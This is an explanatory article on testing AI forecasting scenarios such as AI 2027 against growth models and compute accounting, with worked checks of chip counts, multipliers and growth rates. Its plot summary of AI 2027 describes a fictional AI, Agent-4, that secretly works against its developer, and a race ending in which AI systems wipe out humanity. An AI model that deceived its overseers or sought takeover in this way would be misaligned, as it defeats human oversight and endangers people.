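# Testing AI Scenarios with Growth and Compute Models

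## What a consistency check does and the economics it rests on

A narrative scenario, such as AI 2027, describes how artificial intelligence and the world might develop as a series of dated events. These scenarios usually include numbers, such as how much computing power (compute) the leading companies own in a given year, how much AI speeds up research, what share of human work machines have taken over, and how fast the economy grows. A consistency check tests whether those numbers can all hold at once under a stated model, which is a set of equations relating the quantities to one another. It does not test whether the story is likely, which is a harder question.

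The simplest consistency check needs only arithmetic, not economics. Suppose that in a scenario, a company doubles its compute every year and has ten times its original compute after two years. Doubling every year would give it only four times as much. To reach ten times, its compute would have to grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ each year, doubling about every seven months. Either one of the two figures is wrong, or the author has used "compute" in two senses.

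Readers and authors easily miss clashes like this. The two figures may be pages apart, and nobody compares them directly because one is a rate and the other a total. People also pay more attention to events, such as a chip deal, a breakthrough or a government's reaction, and each event can follow sensibly from the one before it while the quantities become inconsistent. Kok and Van Delden (2009), writing about desertification, define a scenario as an internally consistent story that can be told in words and numbers, so the story of the company with tenfold compute is not yet a scenario by their definition.

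Arithmetic alone catches the clash above. A model earns its keep with numbers that do not look related. Take a story in which world output grows 30% a year, the stock of machines and buildings grows in step with it, and that stock is worth three years of output. Nothing there conflicts on its face. But capital has to come from somewhere, and the standard equation for it, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives in a note, is

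$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

where $K$ is capital, $Y$ is output, $s$ is the share of output that people invest and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Put wear at 5%. Capital that grows 30% a year then needs new investment equal to 35% of itself, and if capital is three times output, that comes to 105% of output. People would have to invest more than they produce. The story fails, and no amount of rereading would have shown why.

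### Three verdicts, each relative to a model

A check can end in three ways. The story is inconsistent if its numbers can't all be true together under any values the model allows, and consistent if they can under at least one set of values. It is undetermined if the author left out a quantity the model needs, or if equally defensible values for some parameter give opposite answers.

All of these depend on the model's assumptions. The 105% above rests on a 5% rate of wear and capital worth three years of output. If advanced factories produced so much that capital was worth only one year of output, the investment needed would drop to 35% of output, which is high but possible. An author whose scenario fails a check can therefore change the story, or say which of the model's assumptions is wrong for the world they describe and defend that claim. The second option is respectable, and it gives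 readers a specific claim to debate that was missing from the story, such as "capital becomes three times as productive".

Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one. If the model holds, a failure rules out every future with that combination of numbers, while a pass shows only that the combination is possible. Many conflicting scenarios can pass. A scenario in which compute doubles each year for two years and ends at four times its starting level passes, as does one in which it triples each year and ends at nine times, and one in which it never grows, though at most one of these will happen. A pass is also easy to manufacture. Someone with enough free parameters can tune a model until it fits the scenario, and a model whose inputs come from the scenario will reproduce it, a fault known as circularity.

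### The basic quantities

Growth compounds, so a quantity growing at rate $g$ a year doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. That is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, 3% annual growth raises the total by about a third, while 30% multiplies it by nearly fourteen. If a scenario gives a growth rate in one place and a later total in another, readers can check whether the two agree by compounding the rate from the starting level.

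Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company has four times the hardware after two years, and its programmers can get the same result with 2.5 times fewer operations, its effective compute has grown $4 \times 2.5 = 10$ times. The story at the start of this section would be consistent if the author meant hardware in one passage and effective compute in the other. But an author who starts from the tenfold figure and multiplies again by the gain in algorithmic efficiency has counted that gain twice.

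Economists describe output as the result of combining inputs, typically capital, labour and the current level of technology, which one can think of as the stock of useful ideas. A common textbook form is

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

with $A$ for technology and $L$ for labour. Double the capital alone and output rises by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or 26%. This is what diminishing returns means: more machines add less and less when there is nobody new to run them. Double capital and labour together and output doubles. As Davidson explains it, one could copy every factory along with its workers and make everything a second time, and the copies would not need a second set of ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design. If technology doubles as well, output goes up fourfold. That extra gain is the source of most arguments for very fast growth.

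Growth models differ in which inputs they explain. An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes, as nearly all models do for capital through the investment equation above. It is exogenous if the modeller supplies its path, for instance by using United Nations projections for population. A model with exogenous technology cannot be used to test whether a scenario's rate of invention is possible, because the modeller supplied that rate.

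How far machines can stand in for people depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written $\sigma$. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, the scarce input holds back the whole. Consider a fixed human workforce and a stock of machines that count equally in production:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

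At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. If both inputs start at 1 and the number of machines grows a hundredfold, an elasticity of 0.5 raises output to 1.98 times its starting level, and no number of machines can more than double it. With an elasticity of 1, output rises tenfold, and with 2, about thirtyfold. An author who gets a twentyfold rise from those machines has assumed an elasticity of about 1.4, probably without knowing it. If the evidence cannot settle whether the true value is nearer 0.5 or 1.4, the verdict should be "undetermined". In many of the models that Davidson reviewed, explosive growth requires the elasticity between capital and labour to exceed 1. That condition is weaker than perfect substitution. It requires only that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can replace a worker entirely.

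In a semi-endogenous growth model, ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. One simple version makes the growth rate of technology proportional to $S/A^{\beta}$, where $S$ is research effort, $A$ is the level of technology and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Steady growth then requires research effort to grow $\beta$ times as fast as technology. If $\beta$ is 2, a research workforce growing 4% a year sustains technology growth of 2%. If the workforce stays constant, growth fades towards zero. Davidson put about 75% probability on this family of models explaining the steady growth of the past century. The models imply that growth will slow as the human population levels off, but they can imply that it will speed up if AI systems join the research workforce.

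Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces what has already happened. If the record shows research effort growing 4% a year and technology 2%, then $\beta$ is $4/2 = 2$, and a scenario with effort rising steadily at 10% a year can support long-run technology growth of at most 5% a year. The weak point is the choice of record. Davidson describes a model that the economist David Roodman fitted to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE. Its median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Calibrating to the years since 1900 instead gives growth of 2% or 3% a year until 2100. Both fit their data well, though Roodman's model predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world had. Davidson traces this error to the assumption that more output leads to more people, which held for most of history but stopped holding in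 the late nineteenth century.

### Explosive growth and the record behind it

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate. Much of the later debate has kept this definition. The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but it is precise enough to test a scenario against.

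| Growth per year | Where it occurred | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | World output, first exceeded around 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | World output, first exceeded around 1400 | about 230 years |
| 2% | Output per head in the richest economies since 1900 | 35 years |
| 3% | World output, first exceeded shortly after 1900 | 23 years |
| 9.5% | China, average for 1979–2018 | under 8 years |
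| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2.6 years |

The growth rates are Davidson's, and the doubling times are calculated from them. He stresses that the ancient figures are highly uncertain, which makes any curve fitted to them less reliable.

This record can be read in two ways. Output per head in the leading economies has grown at about the same pace for 150 years, which makes 30% growth look absurd. Even China, catching up with technology already invented elsewhere, never sustained more than about 10%. But over ten thousand years the growth rate itself has risen, and it rose from 0.3% to 3% far faster than from 0.03% to 0.3%. Anyone in 1400 or 1900 who ruled out faster growth than had yet been observed would have been wrong.

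Davidson's account combines the two. For most of history, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, richer families in developed countries began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop, and growth became steady. AI systems that could do the work of people would restore the loop, because output can buy more of them. The argument depends on whether they could do all of the work that matters. A few essential tasks left to humans might hold the rest back, and so might regulation, slow physical experiments or the transport of materials. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some such bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on that question.

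Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He reached this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then has this effect. The economists in the most thorough survey he found were far more sceptical. Their mean estimate for growth in world output per head to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But they had not been shown the longer record or asked about advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would expect if such systems existed. In 2021 Davidson also took the absence of any acceleration in economic statistics as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years, the period in which stories like AI 2027 are set.

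The disagreement was just as wide four years later. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with the claim that world output could grow more than 30% in a single year. These views are too far apart to reconcile by changing one parameter, so anyone writing a scenario has to decide which view of how production works to adopt.

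The definition refers to the world, not to one country, and people often confuse the two. If an economy that makes up a quarter of world output grows 30% in a year while the rest of the world grows 3%, world output grows $0.25 \times 30 + 0.75 \times 3 = 9.75\%$. That would be extraordinary, but still far short of explosive growth.

### The precedent in environmental research

Environmental researchers have been pairing stories with models for decades. In the best-known approach, "story and simulation" (SAS), a group of experts and interested parties writes storylines, modellers turn them into inputs, and the writers revise the storylines after seeing the results. Joseph Alcamo set out the approach for the European Environment Agency in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001) and looked back on how it had worked in *The SAS Approach* (2008).

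One of his cases is the World Water Vision, an international exercise that produced scenarios of the world's fresh water in 2025. Its panel of 17 disagreed at first about whether to write stories, which the public would read, or run models, which would produce the numbers engineers would expect. Numbers could also serve as a "consistency check" on the many views in the stories. The panel did both. It drafted storylines, converted them into figures for population, economic growth and the like, ran the models to see whether those figures agreed with the water use described in the storylines, and rewrote. It repeated the whole cycle twice. Readers can also make small checks on the finished text. The business-as-usual storyline puts more than 80% of the world's people in developing countries in 2025, which is consistent with its figures of 6.4 billion out of 7.8 billion, or 82%.

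Climate researchers took the method further with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five narratives of how societies might develop over this century. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) presents the narratives and explains why numbers alone are not enough. No equation can project the quality of institutions or political stability, but both affect the variables that equations can project. The narratives explain why population, incomes and technology move together as they do. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how other teams then quantified the narratives with three models of economic growth and six integrated assessment models, which solve for energy, land use and emissions together. Running several models on the same narrative let the teams separate the effects of the narrative from those of the model.

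Two of the results are examples of consistency verdicts. The first concerns a very high level of warming that climate scientists had already been using as a standard case, in which radiative forcing, the extra energy that the climate system takes in, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. When the teams ran all five pathways without new climate policy, only one reached that level, a world of rapid growth on abundant fossil fuel. The third pathway, a poor and divided world called Regional Rivalry, reached about 7.2. Rich societies adapt more easily, so a study that combined the most extreme warming with the most vulnerable population would have described a world that none of the five pathways produced. Riahi and colleagues suggested testing whether a variant of Regional Rivalry with faster economic growth could reach 8.5, and did not declare the combination impossible.

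The second result is that every model that tried found it infeasible, starting from Regional Rivalry, to hold forcing to 2.6 watts per square metre, the level that goes with limiting warming to 2 °C. From the fossil-fuelled pathway, one model (WITCH-GLOBIOM) failed to reach the same target and the others that ran it succeeded, so the result depended on the model. Riahi and colleagues insist on distinguishing such findings from infeasibility in the real world. A model may have no solution because it lacks some option for cutting emissions, because it limits how fast a technology can spread, or because prices rise so high that the equations no longer solve. A scenario that a model can solve may also be politically unachievable. The Regional Rivalry result needs further caution because the teams chose the climate policies for each pathway largely to reinforce the difficulty described in its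 narrative, so some of the failure came from their assumptions.

Writers of AI scenarios can borrow this procedure more easily than its models. Davidson lists the study by Riahi and colleagues among those that assume technology grows exponentially at a rate set outside the model. That assumption is reasonable for a century of climate policy, but it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. Testing a scenario in which AI speeds up invention requires a model in which research, automation and output affect one another.

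The difficulties of turning words into figures carry over to AI scenarios. The World Water Vision team relied on their best judgement for this step. Alcamo lists two drawbacks of the whole approach: this "conversion problem" and the difficulty another group would usually have in reproducing a storyline. He also warns that an exact figure, such as 22 gigatons of carbon dioxide in 2100, gives a false sense of knowing the future. To handle the conversion, the climate teams had groups of five to ten experts write tables before anyone ran a model. The tables described in words what a modeller should assume for each pathway about things such as technology and energy demand.

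## Turning a story into numbers that can be tested

The climate teams wrote their tables before anyone ran a model. Writers of AI scenarios usually publish a finished story with its figures scattered through the text, notes and charts, so anyone who wants to test one has to build the table afterwards. This takes five steps.

1. List every dated quantity and note where it came from. Footnotes and appendices count, because writers often put their most exact figures there.
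2. Separate what the authors state from what they imply. If China has 3 million AI chips and these are 12% of the world's, they have stated two numbers and implied a third, a world total of 25 million.
3. Convert everything to common units. Chips of different makes become equivalents of one reference chip, and anything that grows gets an annual factor or a doubling time.
4. Mark which quantities depend on which.
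5. Record a role for each. An input comes from outside the story, a result follows from other numbers in it, and decoration is a number that no other number depends on.

Whether a part of the story is an input, a result or decoration depends on the test. A committee vote can decide the whole plot, but it is decoration when the test uses a growth model, because none of the model's equations include it. The speed of AI research has two roles, since it is a result of how capable the AI systems are and an input to the date when better ones arrive.

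### AI 2027 as a table

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. Agent-3 outperforms every human coder in March, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower exposes this in October, and a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer successors, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in control of superintelligence.

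The table below lists figures that a model could use, and one that it couldn't. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. An AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The revenue and cost figures come from a box of 2026 metrics in the online edition of *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that the authors work for.

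| Quantity | Date | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's chips | Late 2025 | 2.5 million H100e, drawing 2 GW | Input |
| Largest training run its new datacentres allow | Late 2025 | $10^{28}$ operations | Result |
| China's chips | Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e, 12% of the world's | Input |
| OpenBrain's revenue | 2026 | 35 billion dollars | Input |
| OpenBrain's compute costs | 2026 | 40 billion dollars | Input |
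| Anti-AI protest in Washington | Late 2026 | 10,000 people | Decoration |
| Copies of Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | Result |
| World's chips | August 2027 | 83 million H100e (implied) | Result |
| OpenBrain's chips | August 2027 | 17 million H100e (implied) | Result |
| Copies of Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | Result |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Result |
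| | January 2027 | 3 | Result |
| | March 2027 | 4 | Result |
| | June 2027 | 10 | Result |
| | August 2027 | 25 | Result |
| | September 2027 | 50 | Result |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Equals the best human coder, but faster and cheap enough to copy | Input |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | The same for every mental task in AI research | Result |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (race) | Vastly better than the best human researcher | Result |
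| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 (race) | Much better than the best human at every mental task | Result |
| Remote jobs of 2024 done by AI | October 2027 | 25% | Result |
| Robot production | Mid-2028 (slowdown), end of 2028 (race) | 1 million a month | Result |
| Robot economy's doubling time | End of 2028 (race) | About a year alone, less with outside trade | Input |

Comparing the story's figures with each other reveals some inconsistencies. For example, the story describes a training run of $10^{28}$ operations as a thousand times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But it puts GPT-4's training run at $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which makes the ratio 500. Nothing later in the story depends on this ratio, so a tester can use 500.

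The discrepancy in chip numbers is more serious. In August 2027 the main Chinese site has 5 million H100e, which is 60% of China's compute, so China has 8.3 million. China has 10% of the world total and OpenBrain has 20%, which gives 83 million for the world and 17 million for OpenBrain. But a footnote to September gives OpenBrain 100 million, more than the whole world had a month earlier. Perhaps this figure was meant to be the world's stock, not the company's. The choice affects the plot, because the same footnote has Agent-4 needing $4 \times 10^{28}$ operations and training in about three weeks on a large part of the company's chips. If each chip delivers $10^{15}$ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, training takes 12 days on 100 million chips and 68 days on 17 million, even if OpenBrain uses every chip it has.

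Converting to annual growth factors would have pointed to the same problem. OpenBrain's stock grows about threefold a year if it rises from 2.5 million in late 2025 to 17 million, and about 7.5-fold a year if it rises to 100 million.

The counts of AI copies also contain smaller inconsistencies. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, or four copies per coder, but according to a footnote, about eight copies work together as one coder. These figures agree only if each team of eight is worth two of the best human coders. In October 2027, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies in the race ending and 500,000 in the slowdown ending, although both endings start from the same moment. The larger number might include copies that do no research.

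Slips like these are unsurprising in a text that several people worked on. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, four forecasters wrote the content and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it to be more engaging. The project also offered readers 100 dollars for any error they found. A tester has to work out which figure fits the rest of the story. Always trusting footnotes over the main text wouldn't work, because the figure of 100 million chips is in a footnote.

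### Reading vague claims

Some of the most important claims have no number. In October 2027 a newspaper reports evaluations showing that Agent-4 can automate most white-collar jobs. "Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to job titles, hours of work or wages. On its own, the claim could also be about what AI can do or what it already does. It has to be about ability, because in the same month AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year.

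Even the 25% figure for remote jobs needs converting before a growth model can use it, because those models usually work with a share of all tasks or all labour. The paper does not give remote jobs' share of employment, but if it were a third, AI would be doing about 8% of all jobs.

The scenario describes GDP growth in 2028 as "stratospheric". An appendix gives a figure that can be tested, with growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, from a starting point at which the economy doubles roughly every twenty years. A factor of $10^{1.5}$ is about 32, which shortens the doubling time to 7.6 months. Output would then triple every year, far exceeding Davidson's 30% threshold. This result is sensitive to the exact exponent, since one order of magnitude would mean growth of 41% a year and two would mean a 32-fold increase a year.

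Ambiguous wording can make an equally large difference. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which announces the same team's later scenario, AI 2040, describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year". If the growth rate doubles each year from 3%, the economy is a little over four times as large after five years, but if the economy itself doubles each year, it is 32 times as large.

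When the text can be read in two ways, the tester should test both readings and report which one passed. Almost any story is easy to refute if the tester can pick the reading that fails, and picking the one that passes without saying so hides an assumption.

### Which date, and which ending

A scenario's date can be its authors' median, with even odds of the event coming earlier or later, or their mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode is earlier than the median. AI 2027 uses the mode. The AI Futures Project said in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been the most likely year at publication and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing and that other members' medians ran into the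 early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The authors call the pace within 2027 roughly their median guess, but find it plausible that the same progress could go up to five times slower or faster, so a year's events could take as long as five years or as little as ten weeks. The story therefore combines a modal starting date with a median speed. A tester who fills a model with the authors' median values will probably get a superhuman coder later than March 2027, which would not contradict the story. The useful comparison is between intervals, such as the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

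The AI Futures Project also becomes less confident as the story goes on, and describes April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It extrapolated the chips of 2026 from trends and was fairly willing to defend them, so a fault found there counts against it more than a fault in the robots of 2028.

The two endings share everything before the October vote. The authors wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay on the institute's site, he wrote that he thought only the race ending was realistic and that the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". His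 objection is that the slowdown ending is unlikely, not that it is inconsistent. The race ending is the better choice for someone who has time to test only one, because it is closer to what the authors expected.

The slowdown ending, however, has more figures than the race ending. In February 2028 its latest system, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200 and runs as 400,000 copies at 75 times human speed, while the race ending has nothing so exact for that date. But a table that combined this multiplier with the race ending's superintelligence in December 2027 would describe a world that appears in neither ending. Riahi and colleagues warned climate researchers about much the same mistake.

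Robot production is the clearest case. It reaches a million a month by the end of 2028 in the race ending, but by the middle of that year in the slowdown ending, even though superintelligence arrives four months later there. This is odd but not a contradiction, since the endings are separate worlds. It may matter that the mid-2028 date is a projection made within the story in February, while the end-of-2028 date is something that happens in the story.

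### Finding the numbers that carry the rest

Most of the figures in a long scenario could change without affecting the rest of it. A tester can find the exceptions by working backwards from the outcome, halving or doubling each number along the way, and checking what else changes.

The outcome here is superintelligence in December 2027. For each step between milestones, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to improve the software, then shortened that time to account for the help they expected from AI. The date therefore depends on when the superhuman coder arrives, how much human-paced research lies between the milestones, and the multipliers. The table doesn't give the amount of research, but it can be calculated from the dates and multipliers. The multiplier is 4 from March to May, so those three months produce 12 months of human-paced progress. It is 10 in June and July,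 which adds another 20 months. Getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher therefore takes 32 months of human-paced work.

Holding each multiplier until the next one appears, the whole period from January to September 2027 comes to

$$2 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 + 2 \times 10 + 1 \times 25 + 1 \times 50 = 113 \text{ months},$$

or more than nine years of algorithmic progress in nine months. Two-thirds of it happens in August and September. The authors never give this total, yet a model of AI research has to be able to produce it.

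Halving the multipliers from June onwards doubles the time each later step takes, if each milestone still needs the same amount of research. Superintelligence then arrives around the middle of 2028 instead of in December 2027. Delaying the superhuman coder by a year delays everything after it by a year, while doubling the size of the protest in Washington doesn't change any of the dates.

The number of AI copies matters less than it seems. Multiplying copies by speed gives Agent-3 the working time of 6 million people in March and Agent-4 that of 15 million in September, an increase of 2.5 times. Meanwhile, the multiplier rises from 4 to 50, or 12.5 times. Extra labour cannot account for that, particularly as OpenBrain is running short of compute for experiments. AI 2027 attributes the highest multipliers largely to better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run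 and learning from them. It gives one figure for this, in early 2027, when Agent-2 has the taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. After that it gives only descriptions, such as "qualitatively better" than any human, so modellers have to choose their own numbers for one of the scenario's most important inputs.

In 2026, OpenBrain's revenue is 5 billion dollars less than its spending on compute. Investors evidently cover the difference, so no event in the plot depends on what customers pay. But once a modeller limits how much investors will lend, the number of chips OpenBrain can buy depends on its revenue.

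The authors gave their arguments for most of these numbers elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists separate forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, and complains that many readers missed them. A tester should note which forecast each figure came from, to avoid checking the figure against its own source.

### Scenarios that start from variables

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead chose two variables before writing the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. The scenarios differ in whether automated research brings rapid progress towards general-purpose agents or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario opens with a list of assumptions and has two endings.

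Two yes-or-no variables can produce only four cases, so the scenarios depend on more than two. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it judged relevant to decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It treated each as true or false, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then grouped the rest into about ten types.

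Several of the nine have numerical thresholds, which save the tester much of the work that vague claims require. Automated AI research means that AI speeds up the entire research process at least threefold. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A powerful open-weight model is one that anybody can download and took more than $10^{27}$ operations to train.

Comparing such thresholds with another scenario still requires a conversion. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, but it covers only algorithms, which the authors estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra compute and continues at its normal speed. If "entire" includes both halves, a multiplier of $m$ makes overall progress $(m+1)/2$ times as fast as normal, so a threefold speed-up needs a multiplier of 5. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 5 between March and June.

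The discarded combinations are also useful, because readers can check the Centre's judgments about which assumptions are inconsistent. One combines a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. The Centre's list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which rules out an American front-runner at least a year ahead of everyone, but not a Chinese one. But when the Centre explains the exclusion, it describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year, and under that definition there is no conflict. The Centre did not consider every excluded combination impossible. It said that powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse were not unlikely, but left that combination out because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers.

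This design makes it much easier to see what separates one future from another. In the scenario called Plateau, the largest public models of mid-2026 have used more than 100 times the compute of GPT-4, or over $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations by Kokotajlo and colleagues' figure. A company called FrontierAI then starts a training run in early 2027 with five times more compute than any public model. That is at least $10^{28}$ operations, the size of run that OpenBrain's datacentres allow. In one ending the run brings only modest gains and an "AI winter" follows, while in the other it produces a reliable agent. Compute accounting cannot distinguish these endings from each other or from AI 2027, because they differ in how much ability the same compute produces. A test has to examine the relationship between compute and ability.

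Mistakes in the quantities are harder to catch. A threshold limits a value on only one side, so a speed-up of 3 and one of 300 both count as automated research, and a true-or-false parameter doesn't include a date. The clash over OpenBrain's chips was found because the authors had given enough figures to calculate the same quantity in two ways. To run Plateau through a growth model, the modeller would have to supply the number of chips, the spending and the rate of software progress, and whether the scenario passed would depend heavily on those choices.

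## Checking that the compute adds up

A company has a fixed amount of compute in any month. Compute used for one purpose isn't available for others, and the total has to match what the company paid for. These relationships hold by definition, so a scenario that breaks one of them is wrong whatever one believes about AI.

The number of operations a company can perform each second is

$$C = N \times P \times u$$

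where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak rate of each chip and $u$ is utilisation, the share of that peak the company gets in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses a utilisation of 20% to 60% for large training runs. The company then divides $C$ among training new models, running experiments, running copies of finished models and anything else it does, and the shares have to add up to 100%. Spending is quantity times price, or $N$ times the cost of having one chip for a year.

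Combining these quantities gives the size of training run that a budget can support. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at 24,000 to 48,000 dollars, including its share of the server and network. At 36,000 dollars each, 10 billion dollars buys about 280,000 H100s. With a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, they perform about $10^{27}$ operations in 100 days. A scenario in which a company does the same run in 100 days on 1 billion dollars' worth of H100s underestimates the hardware needed by a factor of ten.

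### From chips to copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks a little shorter than the average word. To produce one token, a model uses each of its active parameters (the numbers in the network that take part in that step) for roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with $A$ active parameters therefore needs about $2A$ operations per token. If each copy produces $v$ tokens a second, and the company sets aside $C_{run}$ operations a second for running copies, the number of copies is

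$$n = \frac{C_{run}}{2Av}$$

One million chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second and 30% utilisation, deliver $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second. A model with $10^{12}$ active parameters needs $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token, so the chips produce $1.5 \times 10^{8}$ tokens a second. That is enough for 15 million copies at 10 tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at fifty times that speed. The company can run more copies or faster ones, but a scenario with 15 million copies at the higher speed would need fifty times as much compute as the company has.

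The formula ignores memory, so it gives an upper limit. For every token, a chip also has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the text so far, and it performs no operations while it waits for them. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, which depends mainly on raw operations, and less accurate for work that depends on memory.

### AI 2027's chips, step by step

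The compute figures in AI 2027 come from Dean, who co-wrote the scenario. His *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates the world's supply of chips and the leading company's share, then how that company divides its share and how many copies of its AI it can run. He describes the first two steps as relatively independent of the scenario, and the later ones as far more dependent on its rapid AI progress.

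He expects chips to become 1.35 times more efficient each year and the quantity produced, measured by area, to grow 1.65 times, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, limit the quantity. The world's stock rises from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. These figures are consistent with each other, since the stock grows almost twelvefold in three years, or 2.27 times a year, and adding each year's production to the previous stock gives roughly the next total.

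The leading company's share of the compute in use rises from 5% to 20% over the same three years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Since total compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, the company's own compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. That is about fortyfold in total, from 460,000 H100e to between 15 and 20 million. The 100 million chips that Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain in September 2027 match Dean's figure for the whole world three months later. Dean also gives Agent-4 a far smaller training run, an extra $10^{28}$ operations over about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's run needs more than twenty times as many operations a second.

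Dean lists owners and users of compute separately because the leading company would rent most of its chips. His owners' shares for 2027 add up to exactly 100%, but the two lists are inconsistent for xAI. He says that xAI uses all the compute it owns and nothing else, but gives it 9% of the world's compute as an owner and 12% as a user. The difference of 3 million H100e doesn't affect OpenBrain.

The leading company's share of the world's compute also can't exceed 100%, a limit that is easy to miss when looking only at growth rates. If the share kept growing by a factor of 1.5 each year after 2027, it would reach 100% around the end of 2031. After that, the company's compute could grow no faster than the world's stock.

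Within the company, Dean moves compute from customers and training runs towards research:

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

Both columns add up to 100%. Dean holds the share for running AI researchers at 6% because he expects a shortage of compute for experiments, not of labour. Estimating how much that shortage slows research would require a model of research.

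### Testing the copies

For the last step, Dean used memory speed instead of operations. He imagined a specialised 2027 chip that matches 100 H100s in operations and 200 in memory speed, running a model with 10 trillion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running 30 times faster therefore cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, which is a much worse trade than the formula suggests.

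His figure for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, and it passes the memory test. If four chips share each instance of the model, they can read 2,880 terabytes a second, or 12.5 terabytes per token at that speed. The parameters take up 5 terabytes, which leaves 7.5 for the records of about 300 copies at 25 gigabytes each. A thousand groups of four can then run 300,000 copies, provided that the chips in a group lose no time communicating.

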